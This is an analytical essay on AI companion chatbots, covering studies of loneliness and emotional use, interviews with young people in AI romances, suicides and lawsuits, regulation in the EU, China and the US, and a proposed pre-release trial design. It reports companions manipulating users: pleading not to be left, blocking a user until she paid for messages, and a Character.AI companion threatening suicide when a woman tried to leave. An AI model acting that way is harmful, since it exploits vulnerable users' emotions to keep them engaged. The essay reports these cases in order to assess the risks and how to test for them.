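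Their definition of social use was also broad enough to include asking for advice about life decisions. A woman might ask ChatGPT whether to leave her husband and feel isolated four months later because she had left him. The researchers asked about breakups, house moves and other major events. These didn't predict more chatbot use, which makes this explanation less likely. But a slowly worsening depression wouldn't appear on a list of events, and it could lead first to more chatting and later to more isolation.

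The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because it held up on both measures. If lonely people are more likely to use chatbots, a survey comparing users with non-users at one point in time will tend to make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

### What people do on ChatGPT

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to say, but the company that runs a chatbot can analyse the conversations themselves. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. The classifiers looked for signs such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "honey", and no human read the conversations.

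The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. They counted someone as a heavy user if that person had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Even among these heavy users, who numbered about 6,000, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional signs. Such signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

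Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users for up to three months. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less common, though they became more common in a minority of people. This counts against the idea that heavy users' conversations generally become more emotional over time. However, three months may be too short to detect that change, and for some users it may have happened before the study began.

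The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey. A minority of respondents called ChatGPT a friend, and they tended to have more emotional conversations, so the classifiers were detecting a real difference between users. But the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people the researchers were most interested in.

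Researchers can see from usage logs what people do, but not why. In ordinary use, spoken conversations triggered most of the emotion classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones. People probably choose voice when they want a more personal conversation, so this difference doesn't show that talking aloud makes them, or ChatGPT, more emotional. When Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, ChatGPT was more empathic in text. Phang and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the model or events in users' lives caused the increases they saw in some people.

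### Sixteen young people and their AI partners

Interviews can capture what classifiers that count pet names miss, such as how it feels when a companion of six months asks whether you really love it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories in a "diary" that looked back over the relationship. Participants had met their companions on 14 services, including Character.AI, Replika, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

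Many of the companions claimed to need their users. One woman's companion kept asking whether she loved him and rejected her assurances that she did. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered if he would stop talking to it when his life improved. Another woman said that her AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app said the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision.

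The most serious report came from a 21-year-old woman on Character.AI. Her companion insulted her, told her to change her dress before a party and, when she tried to end the relationship, said, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew the companion wasn't a real person, but it scared her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

Another user had based this character on a mentally ill figure in a novel, which the woman who received the threat hadn't read. The threat may therefore have come from a model playing the character faithfully, rather than from any attempt by the company to keep her as a customer. Still, the company's product delivered it to someone who hadn't asked for it. She told the researchers she hoped companies would filter what their bots say.

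Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their evidence is much better on what the companions wrote than on how they were designed. Some of the companions also behaved quite differently. DeepSeek turned down one woman's declarations of love for three or four days and told her to love someone in the real world. It accepted them only after she said that the refusals hurt. The Replika companion whose goodbye caused such doubts had also encouraged its user to go out and talk to people. Interviews with customers can't show whether a company wanted the pleading, but internal documents or engagement tests could.

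### What sixteen cases can establish

A single accurate report can show that something is possible. The woman's account is good evidence that a commercial companion system can threaten suicide when a user tries to leave, and a company can no longer reasonably treat that as unforeseeable.

One case is very weak evidence of how often this happens. Even if the 16 participants had been a random sample of young people with AI partners, one case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%. But Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so they probably found people with more intense experiences than most. Some unhappy former users may also have been too ashamed to volunteer.

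The same caution applies to the finding that four of the 16 participants thought, or at least wondered whether, their companion might cross into the physical world or meet them after death. The researchers call this "a surprising 25%" of their small sample. With a random sample of this size, the true figure could be from about 7% to 52%.

### When users say it helped

Chen and Hiniker (2026) report in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* that most of the same 16 people thought the relationship had been good for them overall. An autistic man who saw a therapist twice a week turned to his companions when he had a meltdown between appointments, and said about 20 minutes with them calmed him. A woman with depression and anxiety said she took her medication more reliably. A third participant, who had been shy, said her companion's pep talks gave her the confidence to approach people when she started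 college, and that she made many good friends.

These people's reports of harm and benefit should be held to the same standard. It is more useful to distinguish reports of events from claims about their causes. "It threatened to kill itself" describes an event that a chat log could confirm, while "It gave me confidence" and "it made me fail my exams" are claims about cause. The happy user of Laura, the exercise adviser, can't know what would have happened otherwise, and neither can the new student or the participant who skipped classes to chat. The man with meltdowns has better evidence because he has been through many of them with and without a companion and can compare, though he may turn to it more readily when a meltdown is mild.

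Some effects are hard to classify as benefits or harms, even if the user is right about the cause. One man said his companion had reduced his anxiety so much that he stopped both his medication and his therapy. He counted this as a benefit, but his doctor might have disagreed, since stopping treatment without supervision can be dangerous even for someone who feels better.

The same person can also describe both help and harm. One woman said her companion had taught her to pause when she was angry, but she had become worse at comforting other people and felt addicted. Seven of the 16 participants broke up with their companions, and five of them went back. Another participant began her relationship with a companion after a human boyfriend left her, and deleted the app about two months later because she no longer needed the distraction.

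Users' accounts can also suggest benefits worth testing. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which people described using chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations. The Association for Psychological Science reports a randomised experiment that agrees with these accounts. People who prepared with AI for a hard conversation were more likely to go through with it than people who used AI for something unrelated.

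Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people with AI partners for *The AI Amplifier Effect* and suggest that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state its user is already in. This would help explain why one user recovers from a breakup while another sinks further. But this idea could explain almost any outcome after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's emotional state before they start using a companion and predict who will improve.

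### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants spoke of addiction, and one compared staying away from her companion to coming off drugs. Psychologists use the word more strictly. In December, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a 12-study review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies had demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

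In attachment theory, a bond has four features: you want to be near the other person, you turn to them when distressed, their support gives you the confidence to explore the world, and separation upsets you. Problematic use involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening because it cheers her up may not meet either standard.

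The review is a useful corrective, but it doesn't rule out attachment and addiction to chatbots. The reviewers had lost the records of their original database searches, and the 12 studies they included were not exhaustive. They covered work only up to 2025, and they grouped studies of robots and older chatbots separately from those of language models, which left few studies of each.

Chen and Hiniker's later interviews contain examples of all four features of attachment. People turned to their companions when distressed, drew confidence from them and missed them badly when they stopped using them. But different people described different features, often long afterwards. To demonstrate attachment in the strict sense, researchers would have to find all four features in the same people and show that they last. To test for addiction, researchers could ask users to stop for a month and record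 whether they managed it, and whether their studies or friendships recovered.

Closeness to a chatbot may also be more a matter of degree than of crossing a clinical line. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 users into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people with an intimate bond. The closer groups felt much more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed little between the groups. Users could have a deep bond without thinking that the AI had a mind, which is further evidence that attachment doesn't require the false belief that companion systems are accused of creating.

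Whether compulsive chatbot use qualifies as an addiction matters to a clinician choosing a treatment, or to a court. But a student who misses her exams because she can't stop talking to a chatbot has a problem either way, and a company shouldn't wait for a diagnostic category before acting.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The gravest evidence comes from two suicides that Pang and colleagues mention. A Belgian man died in 2023 after becoming increasingly dependent on a Chai app chatbot over six weeks of conversations. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died after months of romantic conversations with a Character.AI character, and his family sued the company in October 2024.

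These cases don't prove how severe the consequences of virtual relationships can be, as Pang and colleagues say they do. Both people had been talking to chatbots before they died, but that doesn't show that the chatbots contributed to their deaths. In Florida, the family alleged that the chatbot did, but filing a lawsuit doesn't establish it. Chen and Hiniker write that a teenager took his own life in 2024 in the belief that he would join his AI companion. Their source is a newspaper article, which can be evidence of what he wrote but can't establish what he believed or why he died.

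Death counts are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose an app has ten million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. About 1,000 users would die each year even if the app had no effect, and some would have used it on their last day. If the app saved 50 people and contributed to 50 other deaths, the total would still be about 1,000. Families would know about the deaths, but nobody could identify the people the app had saved.

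A case can reveal a fault in a companion system even if it doesn't settle the cause of a death. If a chat log shows that the companion encouraged a suicidal user, or failed to direct him to help, the company has a fault to fix, whatever else was happening in his life. Aviation investigators often treat near misses this way, calling for repairs to a faulty instrument without waiting for a crash rate.

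Records of people's conversations with companion systems are hard to get because the chats are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is examining court documents from cases of alleged harm to learn how the relationships developed and where they went wrong. These documents cover only cases serious enough for somebody to sue, and each side includes the passages that help its argument. The documents could suggest which warning signs to look for, but to find out whether those signs predict harm, researchers would also need the conversations of people who showed the same signs and were not harmed.

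## What should be shown before deployment: standards, law and the burden of proof

Researchers get court documents only after someone has been harmed and somebody has sued. Governments could instead make companies test companion systems before releasing them, as they do with medicines. The dispute over whether they should is largely about who bears the burden of proof while nobody knows whether a system is harmful. If critics bear it, an app stays on sale until they show that it harms people, whereas a company that bears it must show that any harm is acceptably small before it can sell the app.

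### The argument for testing first

The argument for putting the burden on the company runs roughly like this:

1. The effects of months of simulated emotion are hard to foresee.
2. Users can't reliably judge those effects for themselves.
3. Some of the harm may be slow to appear.
4. The company earns money from use, whether or not the use does people any good.
5. Anyone who profits from exposing people to a risk they can't judge should first find out how large it is.
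6. So the company should test the system before releasing it.

Most of this fits the evidence. Few people would have guessed that users would become more attached to a moderately friendly model than to a gushing one. Users preferred the emotional version of Rachael to the unemotional one, but it did not lead them to eat more fruit. On profit, Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the European Policy Centre, writes of a "business logic of emotional connection".

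The evidence that harm develops slowly is weaker, since the year-long surveys found small or inconsistent effects. But the argument depends only on the possibility of slow harm, and the randomised trials, which lasted weeks, were too short to rule it out.

The argument depends mostly on its moral premise, which is too broad as it stands. It would also require clinical trials of novels, which nobody wants, because novelists profit from emotional effects that nobody can foresee. Unlike a novel, a companion app responds to what each user says and can go on for years. It may also attract people who have nobody else to talk to. The duty to test should grow with these features and with what the company claims, so a tutoring program that says "well done" needs very little testing, and an app marketed as relieving loneliness needs a good deal.

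### What waiting would cost

Testing takes time, and meanwhile people who would have benefited go without. Cowie argues that people who believe affective computing could make humanity happier have a duty to counter misguided fears that might prevent it. He also discusses the fear that artificial worlds will become so engaging that people lose the will to deal with the real one. He thinks this can't be ruled out, though nobody has shown that it is likely. He recommends monitoring it and telling the public that there is no obvious reason to expect effects that are especially harmful or hard to control.

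Cowie wrote this before language-model companions existed, but he is right that delay also harms people. Suppose that in its first year a therapy chatbot would help 20,000 people recover who would otherwise stay ill. A year of extra testing would leave them ill for longer, and newspapers would not report on them because nobody could tell who they were.

The harm done by delaying a release depends on what the company holds back. Therabot reduced symptoms compared with a waiting list, so delaying something like it could do real damage. But in the trial that varied a model's warmth, the friendlier versions left people no healthier after a month. If a company released a plain version and held back the affectionate one, its users would lose some enjoyment and probably not much else. It therefore makes sense to apply the burden of proof to particular features, such as claims to have feelings or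 pleas for the user to stay, rather than to chatbots as a whole.

### Trials that go out of date

A company may also object that its model will have changed by the time a trial ends. This has been true of the research so far. The warmth trial used a model from 2024, and people who use Replika or ChatGPT today are talking to different models.

Makers of flu vaccines have a similar problem, since the virus changes every year. Regulators let them update the strains without repeating the original large trials, as long as the rest of the vaccine stays the same. A chatbot company could likewise test a feature thoroughly once, then check after each update that it hasn't changed much. Simulated conversations like those in the audit of apps' goodbyes would cost little to repeat for every new model. If the new model's replies contain pleading more often, or the model scores as more relationship-seeking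 than any version in the trial, the company would need to run another trial.

Such audits compare texts, but a new model could affect people differently even with similar words. In Google DeepMind's experiments, simulated users also drew more manipulative replies than real people did. An audit is therefore better at detecting a change in a system than at estimating how much harm the change will do. Still, companies choose how often to update their models, and if a firm could escape testing by updating more often, it would have a strong incentive to do so.

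### Harms too rare for a trial

Some harms are too rare for any trial of realistic size to find. If each user has a probability $p$ of suffering a certain harm, the chance that a trial of $n$ people contains no cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a useful rule of thumb for the highest rate that a trial with no cases can reasonably exclude:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a trial of 2,000 people finds no cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.15%. In an app with ten million users, that would be 15,000 people. Researchers would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of something that happens to one user in 10,000, and they still wouldn't know whether the app had caused it.

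This is a good reason to keep monitoring after release, but not to skip the earlier trial, which can find common harms while they affect a few dozen volunteers instead of a few hundred thousand customers.

### How far medicines are a guide

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on people in three stages before approval. In the first, a few dozen people take it so that researchers can look for serious side effects and find a tolerable dose. In the second, researchers give it to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In the third, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to either the medicine or a comparison treatment. Doctors and patients keep reporting side effects after the medicine reaches the market, and regulators can restrict or withdraw it.

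Much of this also applies to affective computing. Small early studies limit the number of people at risk. Researchers can vary the level of warmth, as the steering-vector trial did, and a company that has to state its claim in advance can't search the results afterwards for something flattering.

The comparison with medicines fails in several ways. A tablet contains the same substance for everyone, whereas a chatbot writes something different to each user. Patients often can't tell a medicine from a placebo, but people notice whether a chatbot is affectionate, and their expectations may affect how they answer the questionnaires. A doctor prescribes a dose, while users of a companion app decide how long to chat.

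A medicine also has a stated purpose. Regulators accept hair loss from a cancer drug because the drug may save the patient's life, but they have no agreed benefit to weigh against the risks of an AI companion downloaded out of boredom. Most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker can truthfully say it never offered to treat loneliness. Cowie points out that medical research ethics is especially strict because both the risks and the rewards are very high, and he advises researchers to check whether their own work needs that much scrutiny.

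A software company has one advantage over a drug company. It can release a feature to a random tenth of the users who agree to take part, and compare them with the other volunteers before releasing it more widely. The logs will record every conversation, but the company would still have to ask users whether they slept, saw friends or went to work.

### What the IEEE committee wanted

The IEEE draft on affective computing called for systematic analyses of the ethics of emotional nudging "prior to deployment". It recommended that nudging be opt-in, with explicit consent, and that developers log what a system does and, where feasible, how users respond. Users should be able to distinguish a nudge towards healthy eating from one that serves a company's commercial interests. Children and others who can't give adequate consent should have additional protection.

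These recommendations would have addressed the otter that secretly helped Nadia in her savings app. It had no opt-in, and a log would have shown that it appeared when she was tired and low.

The committee also recommended surveys of how long-term contact with affective systems changes people's habits, norms and principles. It wanted data on "infantilization", presumably meaning that people who get constant nudges become less able to manage without them. It said designers of intimate systems shouldn't contribute to users' isolation from other people. For unforeseen effects, it advised looking for correlations between AI use and suspected harms without assuming that one caused the other.

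Only the ethical analysis had to come before deployment. A team could satisfy that request in an afternoon by discussing the otter and writing up its conclusions, without showing the otter to anyone. The 2019 edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* also asked for analysis of "behavioral consequences."

The draft's requests also conflict with each other. Long-term study and logging require a lot of intimate data, but elsewhere the committee recommended restricting the amount and age of the data that organisations hold on individuals. A company could reconcile the two by keeping detailed records only for users who agree to join a study, though these users may differ from others.

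These were a committee's proposals, and none was binding. IEEE has since adopted a formal standard, IEEE 7014-2024, on ethical considerations in "emulated empathy", which covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotional states. The standard is voluntary. It concerns good practice in design and use, so a developer could follow it carefully and still not know whether the product makes people lonelier.

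### What the law requires

Laws can put the burden on different people, and most of the existing ones ask for very little evidence about users' feelings.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What somebody has to show | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Manipulation with actual or likely harm | The authority |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | In force since August 2026 | That people know they are dealing with AI | The company |
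| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | An assessment of risks to minors, before release | The company |
| China's companion rules | In force since July 2026 | Among other things, reminders after two hours | The company |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Notices and a suicide protocol; in a lawsuit, injury | The company; the person suing |

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the act prohibits harmful manipulation and deception, and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The manipulation ban is narrower than this summary suggests. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Process harm alone therefore doesn't breach the ban. The loan version of Nadia's otter might break this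 rule, but the secretly helpful one almost certainly wouldn't, and nor would a plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, calls the act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble".

The act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban doesn't depend on evidence of harm, so a school can't avoid it by using a more accurate detector. The act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data such as faces and voices, so software that infers mood from typed messages mostly falls outside the ban. In other settings the act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings heavier duties. A companion that displays emotion without recognising it isn't high-risk on those grounds.

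For most companion apps, the main duty under the act has been to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Regulators can easily check whether a notice appears, but a notice wouldn't have helped Ruth. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, wrote in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions.

### The KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would change that for minors. It comes closest to reversing the burden of proof because, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, companies would have to prove that their services are safe by design. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

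*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains the main duties. Providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before deployment and, unless they are small companies, monitor them afterwards. That exemption is hard to justify because a company with 20 employees can have a million users.

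Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the duties would apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18. A company that didn't want to check ages would have to treat everyone as a minor. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce the rules.

But a duty to assess risks doesn't necessarily require a trial. A provider might instead submit a long document of reasoned predictions, and Roeingh asks how providers could test for harm that emerges only over time. The worry is the effect of months of messages in which an AI companion tells a child it missed them or promises always to be there, even if any one message seems harmless. Roeingh also notes that the relevant article doesn't expressly address how developers train their models, although training on users' preferences can produce empathic, agreeable behaviour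 that nobody designed.

The proposal's rule on memory shows why regulators need evidence as well as companies. By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. The rule assumes that memory makes the relationship feel continuous. That is plausible, but memory made little difference to most outcomes in the warmth trial. The trial's participants were adults, however, and children may respond differently. Memory can also protect a child, as Roeingh says, because a chatbot with no record of last night's conversation about suicide may miss what today's message means.

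For children under 13, the proposal relies on parents to enable and control access. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) cites a YouGov survey from June in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. The gap suggests that some parents don't know their children are using AI this often, which makes parental controls less useful. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children with generative AI.

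### Reminders, lawsuits and lists of banned designs

China's rules for companion services, in force since 15 July 2026, require a reminder after two hours of use. This is easy to enforce because it only requires measuring time, but a reminder is useful only if people act on it. A company could test whether they do by reminding some users after one hour and others after two, then comparing how long each group stayed and how they slept. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 also included security assessments when a provider launched such a service and when it reached a million registered users.

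American states have relied more on notices, crisis procedures and lawsuits. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) names laws in California, New York and Connecticut. California's SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. It also lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services.

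The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test, but the person suing has to produce the evidence, usually after serious harm has occurred. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million data-protection fine and a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, all within 14 months. Settlements may compensate families, but they end a case before a court decides what caused the death, so other users may learn very little from them.

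Bills in the US Congress would add other duties. A House bill called the KIDS Act would bar chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Guthrie (2026). Senator Curtis's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) defines a "qualified researcher" as someone with relevant expertise and a legitimate research purpose in the public interest. Outside researchers would be a useful check on a company's tests if they had enough data to repeat them.

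The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, still a leaked draft on 9 November 2026, would instead name and ban ten manipulative designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). They include fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. Goutbeek had proposed in April that the act address AI companions. Such a list would suit pleas such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", because an auditor can count them in transcripts without proving that they hurt anybody. It wouldn't work for warmth in general, which can be harmless or harmful depending on the amount and the user.

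### Is there a test for emotional dependence?

There is no agreed test that a company could run and a regulator could check. Researchers can use questionnaires to ask whether people feel sad when their conversations end, but nobody has established the score at which attachment becomes dependence. In the French survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI, but Galissaire warns that this is not evidence of addiction. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to want a companion.

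Emotional dependence means reliance that a user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other support. Asking users to stop using the app for a week, a shorter version of the pause suggested for studying addiction, would test whether they find it hard to cut back. To check for displacement, researchers could ask whom users talked to during that week, and whether the app had cut into sleep, work or time with friends.

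A pause wouldn't be enough on its own to show that a companion app is harmful. Someone would also struggle without her hearing aid for a week, though it isn't bad for her. A lonely man might return to his companion on the second day because he had nobody else, even before he downloaded it. The results could also mean something different for a 10-year-old than for a 17-year-old. Before regulators relied on such a test, researchers would need to show that people who fail it do worse in the following months than similar people who pass.

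### A sample test plan

Suppose a company wants to sell an affectionate companion app to lonely adults. It could first run simulated conversations to check whether the companion threatens users who say goodbye, pleads with them to stay, or makes false claims about what the app can do. These tests take little time and can reveal such faults before the company recruits volunteers.

The company should then state its claim precisely: after three months, users of the affectionate version are less lonely than users of a plain version of the same model, and at most slightly more likely to become dependent. An independent group should register this claim and run the trial, and the company should pay for it.

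The researchers would randomly assign people to the affectionate version of the app, the plain version, or regular phone calls with another participant. They could then test whether the affection helps and whether the app is better than something people could do without it. The participants should be lonely, like the intended customers. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even people who stopped using the app after a week.

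The main outcomes would be loneliness and dependence. Researchers should ask about loneliness on a random morning, not just after a chat, when people tend to feel better. To measure dependence, they could count people who agree to stop using the app for a week but use it anyway, and who also say it has displaced sleep, work or other people. They should also measure time spent with others and ask what users think the app would do in an emergency, since a loneliness scale wouldn't detect Ruth's mistake.

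"No significant difference" in dependence shouldn't count as a pass, because a tiny trial would almost always produce that result. The company should have to show that any increase is below a limit, say 4 percentage points. If 5% of people become dependent on either version, and 650 people finish in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.05\times 0.95}{650}} \approx 0.024,$$

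or 2.4 points. An affectionate version that added no dependence would therefore usually pass. Allowing for people who drop out, the researchers might recruit 1,000 per group, which makes the trial slightly smaller than the steering-vector one. It would also be large enough to detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.16 standard deviations.

A limit of 4 points is generous, though, because it would allow up to 40,000 extra cases in an app with a million users. A limit of 1 point would need about 16 times as many participants, so someone other than the company should decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

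A three-month trial is a compromise. In the warmth trial, people's extra enjoyment of the friendly versions was still shrinking after four weeks, so a shorter trial could measure mostly novelty. The researchers should contact everyone again a month after access ends to see whether any benefit has lasted and whether people who missed the app still do.

A safety committee with no financial interest in the result should be able to stop the trial. If a participant is in crisis, a human clinician should contact them immediately. Halfway through, the committee would compare the groups and withdraw the affectionate version if it was clearly causing more dependence or crises. The threshold for stopping has to be stricter than the usual 5% level, because checking twice at that level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 8%. The committee shouldn't end the trial early on the basis of good results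 on loneliness, since those may fade.

If the app passes, the company should release it gradually and keep a small random group of consenting users on the plain version for a year. It should survey both groups every few months, including people who have left, and let outside researchers analyse the answers. Every credible report of a threat or a missed emergency should lead to an investigation, even if nobody was hurt. After each model update, the company should repeat the simulated conversations and run a new trial if the companion has become more affectionate than the version that passed. It should also write down before launch which results would make it switch everyone to the plain version, because after launch it will have paying subscribers who would miss the affectionate version.
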